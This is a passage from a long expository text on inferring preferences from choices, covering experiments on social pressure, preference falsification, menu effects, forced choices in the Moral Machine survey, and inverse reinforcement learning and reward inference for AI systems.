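To estimate the sanction in dollars, the researchers also needed to know how readily people stay at home for money. They offered thousands of other households up to $10 to complete a short survey. Their model gives a donor the utility

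utility = money left + pleasure from giving − S × (10 − gift),

where the last term applies only to gifts below $10 and only when the donor faces the solicitor. Refusing outright costs about $3.75 for the hospital, which makes S about 0.375, and $1.44 for the research centre. Each dollar given to the hospital therefore spares the donor about 38 cents' worth of discomfort. Pressure alone would not persuade anyone to part with a dollar, but it can persuade someone who gets at least 62 cents' worth of pleasure from giving it.

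Suppose a man can give $5 or nothing, and a $5 gift brings him $4 worth of pleasure. If he gives, he loses $1 on the gift and $1.88 from the discomfort of giving less than $10. If he refuses, he loses $3.75 from that discomfort. So he gives, but he would have been $2.88 better off if he had missed the visit. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about half of the donors were in this position, and that the average visit left a household $1.10 worse off when it was for the hospital and $0.44 worse off when it was for the research centre. People gave to the hospital more often, but they also found it harder to refuse. A charity that judged its visits by donations would therefore wrongly conclude that the hospital's visits pleased people more.

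### Social media as a collective trap

A sanction can arise without anyone deliberately applying pressure. A student may join TikTok because everyone else is there, and her joining makes staying away a little worse for the next student. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would need if all the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked whether users would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participating students, including themselves, deactivate together. The answers had real stakes because a student might later receive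 a randomly chosen offer, and the joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| Others have been asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone stopping together | −$24 | −$6 |

The first row is what economists usually measure, and it suggests that both platforms make their users much better off. According to the last row, the average user would pay to be rid of the platform if the others left too. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would do so. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, because people use something they would rather did not exist.

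The first and last rows differ because they use different baselines, just as the robbery victim gains by handing over her wallet but loses by meeting the robber. In the researchers' model,

value of access given that others use it = value of the platform's existence − utility of staying out while others use it.

The average TikTok user would need $55 to give up the product for four weeks, even though its value to them is −$24. The difference, $79, is what being the only one to leave would cost them. For Instagram, the figure is $53. These amounts are the penalty for not taking part, and they are large enough that users would need payment to give up a product they dislike on balance.

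The students may not be typical. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Some may have put a low value on the platforms because they disapproved of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, but people put a large positive value on the existence of those apps.

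Answers to direct questions are less consistent. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Instagram users would prefer a world without Instagram, but only 33 per cent of TikTok users said the same of TikTok. A student might want to leave TikTok for a month along with classmates without wanting it to disappear. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many users feel trapped, but weaker evidence of how many would abolish the platform.

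When the researchers asked users who wished the platform didn't exist why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. This fear could be exaggerated. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), people who quit Facebook tend to end up better off, even though their friends presumably stay. If the same is true of TikTok, some users are staying to avoid a penalty they only imagine, like someone robbed with a toy gun. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that either real exclusion or a mistaken fear of it could explain their results.

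A company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. iPhones display messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, which shows who doesn't own an iPhone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this may sell iPhones by attaching a stigma to not having one. A platform that ranks its designs by engagement would count such a change as an improvement.

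### Preferences that people hide

Pressure can distort what people say as well as what they do. In 1987, the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived public pressure. It involves speaking or acting as if one had a different preference, not just keeping quiet. It also differs from tactical voting in a secret ballot, where nobody else sees how one votes.

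Preference falsification makes it hard to predict how a group will behave. Suppose ten colleagues all privately prefer salad but order soup to avoid disapproval. Two of them would order salad if one other person did, a third if two others did, a fourth if three others did, and so on up to the tenth, who would wait for the other nine. If one of the first two stops caring what people think and orders salad, the other follows, then the third, until all ten have switched. An observer would think that all ten people's tastes had suddenly changed, when no one's had. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who had wanted it.

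Asking people what they want will not reveal a hidden preference if they fear the consequences of an honest answer. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their individual views. For example, a company might want to know how many of its 2,000 employees distrust the director. It shows half of them, chosen at random, three harmless statements and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half also sees a fourth statement: "I do not trust the director." If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 40 per cent of employees distrust the director. If only 15 per cent say so when asked directly, about 25 per cent are hiding their distrust.

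This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of about 1, the estimate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A direct question to all 2,000 employees would have a standard error of less than 1 point. The method also fails to protect an employee who agrees with all four statements, since answering "four" would reveal their distrust. The company learns how common distrust is but not who feels it, so it cannot use the result to correct any one person's record.

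### When constraint changes what people want

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". Kuran was less optimistic that disguised opinions survive. If older people hide their objections to an institution, younger people may never hear them and may come to support it sincerely. Researchers running a list experiment would then find no hidden opposition among them.

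Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have adjusted to a lack of options. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. When a sanction causes this kind of adjustment, it changes the person's own utility in the formula for observed utility.

The diner might change in this way after years of teasing. At first, they preferred salad by 0.65 units and ordered soup to keep the peace. Gradually they lost their taste for salad, and now they prefer soup by 0.4 units even when eating alone. An observer who removed the colleagues would see the diner order soup at about 60 of 100 lunches and correctly conclude that the diner now likes soup more. But the observer would not learn that the diner once preferred salad, or that teasing had changed this.

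Even with the full history, the observer would have to decide which preference to serve. The earlier one has a claim because the diner formed it without pressure, and the present one because the diner holds it now and has to eat the lunch. Giving priority to the earlier preference is a normative assumption, and it can be harsh. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has also adjusted her wants to fewer options, yet it would be insulting to treat her love of teaching as a symptom of the injury. Dismissing the adapted wants of poor or oppressed people risks the same paternalism as dismissing Janet's choice of job. But accepting those wants at face value lets whoever imposed the constraint benefit from having changed what people want.

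One partial test is to restore the missing options for long enough that people get used to them. If the diner goes back to salad after a year of eating without pressure, the taste for soup probably depended on that pressure, though new companions may have encouraged the change. If they stay with soup, they may have come to like it for itself, or the year may have been too short.

The test is harder to interpret for someone who grew up under the constraint. A girl whose family and school always taught her that women should not work for pay may say she doesn't want to, and may turn down a job when one becomes available. She has no earlier preference to restore. If she takes a job some years later and enjoys it, she may have discovered something she would always have liked or acquired a new taste, and her choices would look the same in both cases.

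## Menus that leave options out

People can also pass over an option because they never noticed it. If the canteen keeps its salad behind a pillar, an observer who sees a diner take soup may learn nothing about whether the diner prefers soup to salad. A choice can be evidence only of how the chooser ranks the available options they noticed and weighed. Economists call these options the consideration set, which can be much smaller than the menu.

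Suppose the diner overlooks the salad on 70 of the 100 days and takes it on each of the 30 days when they see it. The record is again 70 soups and 30 salads, yet this diner prefers salad every time they compare the two. If a is the share of days on which the diner notices the salad, and q is the probability that they take it when they do, then

share of salad = a × q.

The lunch record fixes this product at 0.3 but not its two parts.

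| Days on which the diner notices the salad | Salad chosen when noticed | u(soup) − u(salad), with β at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 60 | 50% | 0 |
| 40 | 75% | −1.1 |
| 30 | 100% | No finite value |

The same calculation applies when diners walk to the soup counter out of habit, but the remedy differs. A sign pointing to the salad would help a diner who had missed it but might do little for one acting out of habit.

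The canteen may also leave out a dish. If the diner would have liked curry far more than either soup or salad, choices between soup and salad will not reveal this, however many are recorded. Under the Luce rule, leaving out curry does not affect the comparison between soup and salad, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on their own utilities. If the canteen added curry and the diner chose it at 50 of 100 lunches, the rule predicts 35 soups and 15 salads at the other 50, which is the same 70 to 30 ratio. In several experiments, however, adding an option changed how people appeared to rank the options they already had.

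### Giving money when taking is possible

In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Usually more than 60 per cent of players pass something, and the average gift is about 20 per cent of the money. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about other people's income, and wrote utility functions that included this concern.

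In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave every player $5 and each dictator a further $5, which the dictator could share in steps of 50 cents. Some versions expanded the menu by also letting the dictator take money from the other player, a stranger. In one of these, both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Stranger's average final amount |
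|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $4.00 |

In a related experiment published in 2008, Nicholas Bardsley also found that people gave less when they could take. His dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

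A fixed liking for generosity doesn't explain these results well. A dictator who gives $1 when she could give nothing has revealed that she prefers giving $1. If she ranks the possible amounts in a fixed order, the chance to take a dollar can change her choice only by leading her to take it. List's averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators (22 per cent) took the dollar, but the share who gave fell by 36 percentage points. Some dictators therefore seem to have switched from giving something to giving nothing, which a fixed order doesn't allow. The first version had only 24 dictators, so chance could account for the difference. But chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the share who gave to 10 per cent when dictators could take $5. A fixed order could explain that fall only if many people liked taking best, giving next, and leaving the stranger's money alone least.

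List suggests that the menu changes what people feel they are expected to do. Giving nothing is the most selfish option when dictators can only give, but it looks moderate once they can also take. A dictator might care only about money, except that picking the most selfish option on the menu feels as bad to him as losing $1.50. When he can only give, he gives 50 cents to avoid that discomfort. If he can take $1, he neither gives nor takes. If he can take up to $5, he takes $4.50, which was the median choice in that version. His utility function is the same in all three versions, but his choices make him look generous in the first, neutral in the second and greedy in the third.

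When the players in the dictator game had earned their money, 66 per cent of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28 per cent took anything. Many dictators passed up money they could have taken, perhaps out of respect for the stranger's work. The experiment shows that a gift in the original game is a poor measure of how much the giver cares about the stranger's income, though it does not show that people are selfish.

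### Driverless cars and the missing third answer

Leaving out an option can matter even more when the missing option is a refusal to rank. The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked how a driverless car should act when it cannot save everyone. It used forced choices, which allow no tie, abstention or further option. Users saw two possible accidents and picked one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. The answers suggested, among other things, that cars should save the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status.

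In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that people had no way to say that features such as gender should not count. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time, and randomly assigned them to one of two formats. In the first, people had to choose which group to save, and 87.7 per cent said the car should save women and kill men. The second also let them answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

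Under the Luce rule with β = 1, the forced answers imply that saving women has a utility about 2.0 higher than saving men (ln(87.7/12.3)). This difference is more than twice the estimated preference for soup over salad, yet hardly anyone wanted a car to act on a preference for saving women. When people are close to indifferent but have to answer, a slight preference can decide nearly every choice.

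In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the third, which made equal treatment sound more pleasant than it is. A car that treats children and elderly people equally will still kill some of them. Bigman and Gray had already tried a blunter version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The wording mattered, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

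Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each of nine features. Setting a slider to the middle gave both groups equal weight. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position for gender and fitness was the middle. Most users still favoured saving the young and saving more lives, as they had in the original survey. The slider settings clearly contradicted the forced choices only on social status, where the forced choices had favoured people of high status.

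This is not fully independent of the users' earlier answers, because those answers set each slider's starting position. Only about a third of users moved the slider for the least adjusted feature. The results were similar among users who moved a given slider, but that group excludes anyone who wanted equality and found the slider already in the middle.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that most people do not want cars to consider gender or fitness. The original survey had estimated only a weak preference for saving women, because its accidents varied in up to nine ways at once and gender seldom outweighed the number of lives. A single question about men and women did not require respondents to weigh gender against anything else. The two sides still disagree about age, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat children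 and elderly people equally.

Part of that gap may exist because Moral Machine participants judged which of two accidents was worse, while Bigman and Gray asked people what rule a car should follow. Someone can think it worse for a child to die than a 90-year-old and still not want manufacturers to write that into software. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 people chose which of two cars they would rather allow on the road, and 89.9 per cent chose the one that considered only facts such as the number of lives over the one that also considered age, gender and status. Policymakers need to know about rules, so the question with three answers is the better guide for them.

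### Choices that rightly depend on the menu

An observer might treat all such changes as mistakes and look for the steady ranking beneath them. The economist Amartya Sen showed that this can be wrong, with an example about fruit. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and out of politeness takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. In symbols, where x is taking nothing, y is taking one apple and z is taking the other,

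from {x, y} she chooses x; from {x, y, z} she chooses y.

These choices violate the weak axiom, since she chooses nothing over the apple on one occasion and the apple over nothing on the other. Yet they are not unreasonable. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

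Menus can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person has no interest in cocaine either way. The offer changes what they believe about the acquaintance, so in the equation action = R(u, b, M), changing M has also changed b. Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a milder case in 1957. A restaurant customer switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, because a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a steak well. Adding frog's legs to the menu changes the customer's choice between the other dishes, which the Luce rule does not allow.

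Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, offer a way to apply revealed preference theory to cases like the apple. They specify which options a norm forbids someone to choose from each menu. An observer inferring a ranking does not count those options as rejected. If good manners forbid taking the last apple, the guest who takes nothing has not revealed that she prefers nothing to an apple. When there are two apples, the norm does not apply, so her choice of an apple reveals that she prefers it to nothing.

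This works if the observer knows the norms from some other source. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on which norms can go on the list, so an observer who guessed them from the choices could explain any choices at all. For example, the observer could suppose that on every occasion a norm forbade all the options the person did not choose, and the choices would then fit every ranking.

### Redescribing the options

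Another repair is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else" are different acts, and the guest likes only the second. Under this description she never reverses a preference, because she declined the first act and accepted the second.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find that redescribing the options saves the theory too easily. The contraction property requires that if someone chooses an option from a large menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest appears to violate this property when an apple disappears from the basket. After the redescription she satisfies it, but only because the smaller menu no longer contains the option she took from the larger one, so the property no longer rules out any choice.

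In *Objects of revealed preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows that an observer cannot rank options from a person's choices if the description of each option includes everything the person might care about. Suppose a man takes an apple when he could have had a banana. He may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for a friend, or like to take whatever is on the left. He may even care that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris. An observer who does not want to prejudge what he cares about must include all of this in the description of the option. But then the same option never comes up twice, and the observer needs to see how the man treats the same option in different choices to build a ranking.

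If the observer describes each lunch in the record by only ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining or whether the diner has company, there are 1,024 versions of soup and as many of salad. Most would never occur in 100 lunches, and few would occur more than once. The observer could fit the record perfectly by giving a high utility to whatever the diner took each day, but would have no basis for predicting what the diner will take tomorrow.

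Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about goods, such as apples and bananas, and not about where they choose or what they leave behind. Schwarz answers that this assumption often misrepresents what people value, and says he knows of no good solution. In a later essay, *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he defends describing outcomes as finely as the person's concerns require. He accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, since we can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. He thinks this is right, because philosophers use the theory to say how a person should pursue their goals, whatever they are. He thinks economists, who want to predict what people buy, mean something else by "utility", and that the dispute is largely about words.

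Someone who has to infer values from behaviour needs to describe options finely enough to capture what the person cares about, but coarsely enough for options to recur. Sometimes such a description exists. Sen describes a person who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake. An observer who records each slice's weight in grams will see the person's preferences seem to reverse when the menu changes. An observer who records only each slice's size rank will see the same choice every time and can predict the next one. But the observer must already suspect that the person is being polite to pick that description.

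The philosopher John Broome proposed a general rule that two outcomes should be treated as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This would let the observer ignore Monday afternoons while still taking manners into account. Schwarz objects that some people have irrational preferences, and a utility function that cannot represent them will misdescribe what those people want. Broome's rule is also a normative assumption, because someone has to decide which preferences are rational before looking at the choices.

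### When an AI system assumes the wrong menu

A program that learns from people's behaviour has to assume what else they could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

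The robot reaches this conclusion by Bayes' rule, with the Luce rule as its model of the shopper. For each reward function r that the shopper might have,

P(r given choice c) ∝ P(r) × exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(x)),

where the sum covers every option x on the menu that the robot assumes. Adding or removing an option changes the sum, and so changes how strongly the same choice counts for or against each reward function.

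To see how much this can matter, suppose a diner who dislikes salt finds only two dishes left, a soup with 4 grams of salt and a stew with 6 grams, and takes the soup. Before seeing the choice, an observer thinks it equally likely that every gram of salt adds half a unit of utility or that every gram removes half a unit. The observer sets β to 1.

| Menu that the observer assumes | Probability that the diner likes salt |
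|---|---|
| Soup and stew (correct) | 27% |
| Soup, stew, salad (1 gram) and fruit (none) | 76% |
| Soup, salad and fruit | 90% |

The last observer makes the worst mistake because the soup is the saltiest dish on the assumed menu, when it was actually the least salty dish the diner could get. Adding the stew to the assumed menu helps, since the diner then appears to have turned down something saltier. But the observer still wrongly thinks that the diner turned down salad and fruit.

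Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mistake in simulations. A simulated person chose the best of a limited set of routes across a grid containing lava. A robot inferred from that choice how the person felt about lava and about spending time on the grid, then planned its own route. The researchers measured regret, which is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew which routes the person had considered, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

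| Where the best route appears | How the assumed menu differs from the real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both menus | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| On both menus | Adds options | −0.04 |
| On both menus | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the assumed menu | Adds options | 0.23 |
| Only on the assumed menu | Does both | 2.06 |

Mistakes about the menu did little harm on average when the person had considered the best route. Freedman and colleagues prove part of this, showing that if the person would make the same choice from either menu, swapping the real and assumed menus turns a loss into an equal gain. The effects of menus that are too short and too long therefore cancel out if the two errors are equally common, though the robot can still do noticeably better or worse in any single case. Menus that were too short tended to make the robot overconfident about what the person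 wanted, and menus that were too long tended to make it underconfident.

In the severe cases, as with the diner and the soup, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad. The robot assumed that the person could have chosen better routes but not the worse ones, so it concluded that the person wanted lava. The regret in the worst case was 24.7. Such cases were rare enough that the median regret was zero in all five groups, so the robot's mistake often did not change how well it did.

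Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err towards assuming a long menu, because a person's choice is then less likely to be the worst option on it. That protects against the largest errors, but a long menu also causes the mistake about the peanuts. In a further simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also rejected a safe route that never reached it, and the regret was 0.67. The researchers also suggest that the robot ask the person what they had considered, which is a better safeguard. If a person does something that the robot's menu rules out, the robot can at least detect that the menu is wrong and fall back on some safe default. All these results come from small artificial worlds with mostly random menus, so they are better evidence of which mistakes to worry about than of how often those mistakes happen.

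### Menus of two answers, and menus that follow tastes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater who compares two answers is choosing from a menu that omits nearly everything the AI model could have written. This omission can be easy to miss because the developer knows exactly which answers each rater saw. Freedman and colleagues, for example, treat the two options in a comparison as the whole choice set.

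Suppose a rater values two dangerous answers at −3.15 and −4, and another rater values two excellent answers at 5.85 and 5. Both differences are 0.85, so with β at 1 each rater picks the better answer 70 times in 100, and the developer records the same result for both pairs. If raters cannot answer "both are bad", the developer cannot tell from these comparisons that neither dangerous answer should have reached a user. The reward model must then use comparisons between other answers to estimate how good an omitted answer would have been.

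Raters have consideration sets too. A rater who misses a false statement in a long answer judges the answer they believe they read. Raters may therefore prefer an answer with a well-hidden error to an honest answer that admits uncertainty, and the developer's reward will then favour errors that are hard to spot.

Choices can also mislead when people with different tastes see different menus, a problem that Kiran Tomlinson, Johan Ugander and Austin Benson called choice set confounding in 2021. Suppose one canteen serves soup and salad, and its diners take soup at 10 of 100 lunches. At a second canteen, the cook has added a curry because the diners like hot food. These diners take soup at 90 of 100 lunches and never order the curry. An observer who pools the records will see that soup is far more popular when curry is on the menu, and may wrongly conclude that curry makes soup look better,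 as the frog's legs did for the steak. If the first canteen added curry, its diners would still mostly eat salad.

Recommender systems constantly create this problem by tailoring each user's menu. Researchers can avoid it by assigning menus at random, as Bigman and Gray did with their two sets of answers. A company that has only records of past recommendations has to correct for how it chose them.

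### Forced choices by language models

Researchers now use forced choices to study AI models as well as people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. They argued that the answers reflect coherent value systems, and that this coherence increases as models get larger. If so, a utility function could summarise a model's choices, and developers could examine that function for values they did not intend.

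In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much such results depend on the response format. They tested 24 language models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured each model's stated preferences by asking which of two values mattered more, and its revealed preferences by giving it 3,000 dilemmas between two actions that served different values. The forced format required the model to pick one of the two options, while the wider format also let it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

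Models often declined to rank two abstract values when they were allowed to. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 per cent for the most decisive model to 100 per cent for the least decisive. A format that required a choice would have recorded all of these answers as preferences.

The researchers then compared each model's stated ranking with its revealed one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

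| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Depending on which of these tests someone ran, they could report that a model acts on its stated values or that it ignores them. The results differ partly because Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values. In the stated preferences, this removed comparisons that a model had settled almost arbitrarily and kept the ones it was decided about. In the dilemmas, it sometimes left too few choices to rank the values. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral in 97 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, the remaining 90 choices amount to less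 than one per pair. A correlation near zero may then mean only that the ranking was mostly noise.

Neutral answers are also ambiguous. A model may have no settled priority between privacy and truthfulness, or its priority may depend on details the question left out. Developers train models to give balanced answers on contested subjects, so "Depends" could also be a learned way of speaking. If a model answers "Depends" and then consistently protects privacy in the dilemmas, its choices are better evidence than its answer of how it will act.

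These findings weaken the case for coherent utilities without refuting it. If a model broke every tie in favour of whichever value came first in the alphabet, its forced answers would be coherent and a utility function would fit them all. Coherent answers therefore don't show whether a model has strong preferences or just breaks ties consistently. They do show that something stable produces them, since a model that broke ties at random would often contradict itself. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about outcomes, whereas Mahajan and colleagues asked about abstract values, and a model might have no clear preference about "justice" in general but a clear one about a particular injustice.

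One result in *Mind the Gap* gives the earlier claim some support. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the values that more capable models volunteered matched their forced choices in dilemmas more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.58. But an ordinary correlation on the same data was 0.42, which could be due to chance, and the pattern disappeared under the other two formats. The models in the study, such as LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-3, are also much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which may have more definite preferences or may just be better at explaining what their answers depend on.

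## The general result: behaviour does not separate goals from errors

Habit, exploration, social pressure and missing options each distort what an observer infers from the lunch record, and the observer can sometimes correct for them with the right data. But suppose the observer knew what the diner would do in every possible situation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call this complete description of behaviour a policy. Many different rewards would still fit it, including exact opposites. Some of this ambiguity would remain even if the diner never made a mistake. The rest arises because the observer doesn't know which choices are mistakes.

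### What a perfect chooser leaves open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, recognised that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, just as a constant utility fits any list of purchases. They therefore searched for a reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward but leaves many others. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard such changes as harmless because they preserve the person's ranking of options.

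Reward shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999, can do more damage. Give every state s a number Φ(s). Then replace each reward r(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward that comes one step later. Shaping adds an amount when the person enters a state and subtracts the same amount when they leave. Over a whole sequence of steps, it therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

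Suppose the diner must turn left at the canteen door for the soup or right for the salad. The diner values soup at 2 and salad at 1, doesn't care about the walk, and gives both steps equal weight. An observer who sets Φ to 3 at the soup counter and 0 elsewhere gets a different reward that fits the diner's choices just as well.

| | Diner's reward | Observer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 3 |
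| Turning right | 0 | 0 |
| Eating soup | 2 | −1 |
| Eating salad | 1 | 1 |
| Total for left, then soup | 2 | 2 |
| Total for right, then salad | 1 | 1 |

According to the observer, the diner loves turning left and dislikes soup. The observer still predicts the diner's choices correctly while the canteen stays as it is, because the inferred reward and the diner's actual reward give the same total for each route. But if the cook swaps the counters, the diner will turn right for the soup, which is still worth 2. The observer will expect the diner to turn left for the salad, because the inferred reward gives that route a total of 4 and the soup route a total of −1.

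The swap would have done no harm if the observer had attached the 3 units to reaching the soup counter rather than to turning left. But the observer could not tell which was right from the diner's behaviour before the swap, because turning left always led to the soup. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard methods cannot guarantee a reward that still works when actions lead to different results or the discount factor changes.

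The observer would discover the mistake by seeing the diner in both canteens. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note that as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if they differ in the right ways, while more demonstrations in a single environment cannot. This assumes that the person chooses optimally except for a known amount of randomness.

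### Fixing one reward

Economists face the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice, the study of decisions with later consequences, such as when to replace an engine. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived independently at closely related models. Both use the Luce rule, with each option's utility equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. To explain the randomness in choices, economists assume that people always take the best option but respond to things the observer can't see, while many AI researchers model the person as receiving a bonus for choosing unpredictably. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value unpredictability for its own sake, but both explanations give the same choice probabilities.

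Finding a reward that fits is easy in this model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the logarithm of each choice probability will do. In the lunch record, soup gets ln 0.7, or −0.36, and salad gets ln 0.3, or −1.20, which differ by the familiar 0.85. The same recipe works for any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the person's reasons. The other rewards that fit have the form

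r(s, a) = ln P(a in s) + c(s) − γ × (average of c over the states that a leads to),

where c can assign any number to each state.

Economists choose among these rewards by fixing the reward of one action, often doing nothing, in every state. If that reward is zero, the formula gives one equation for each state:

c(s) = −ln P(nothing in s) + γ × (average of c over the states that doing nothing leads to).

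When γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, so only one reward remains. Suppose that today's lunch in a canteen has no effect on tomorrow, and that over 100 days the diner takes soup 63 times, takes salad 27 times and skips lunch 10 times. If skipping lunch is worth 0, soup is worth ln(63/10), or 1.84, and salad is worth ln(27/10), or 0.99.

Economists call the fixed value a normalisation or an anchor. It can be an average reward instead of the reward of a single action. In medicine, for example, the observer could use past patients' results to fix the average reward of standard care. Someone who only wants to compare policies in the same environment, with the same discount factor, needs no anchor, because every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives the same differences in value between policies. The anchor matters when the environment changes, or when someone wants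 to interpret the rewards as what the person values.

But behaviour can't confirm that the anchor is right. If skipping lunch is unpleasant when the diner is hungry and harmless otherwise, setting its reward to zero in both states will distort the other rewards. The problem is worse when a person doesn't follow the assumed choice rule, because the method still returns a single reward, which may not be the person's. An anchor therefore removes the ambiguity that remains even when someone chooses perfectly, but it doesn't show which choices are errors.

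### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward r covers what the person wants. The planner p turns that reward into a policy π, and covers everything else, including false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. A pair fits the person's behaviour if

p(r) = π.

The result assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. Even then, any reward fits any policy, because the reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. Three of these artificial pairs are especially simple.

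| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and eats by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the diner does, 0 for anything else | Wanted every lunch exactly as it was |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the diner does, 0 for anything else | Disliked every lunch and chose it anyway |

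The third pair reverses both the planner and the reward of the second, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. This works for realistic pairs too. In the lunch record, a diner who prefers soup by 0.85 and has a β of 1 takes soup 70 times in 100. So does a diner who prefers salad by 0.85 and has a β of −1, which means choosing against their own utility. Observers usually assume without saying so that β is positive, but the record does not show that it is.

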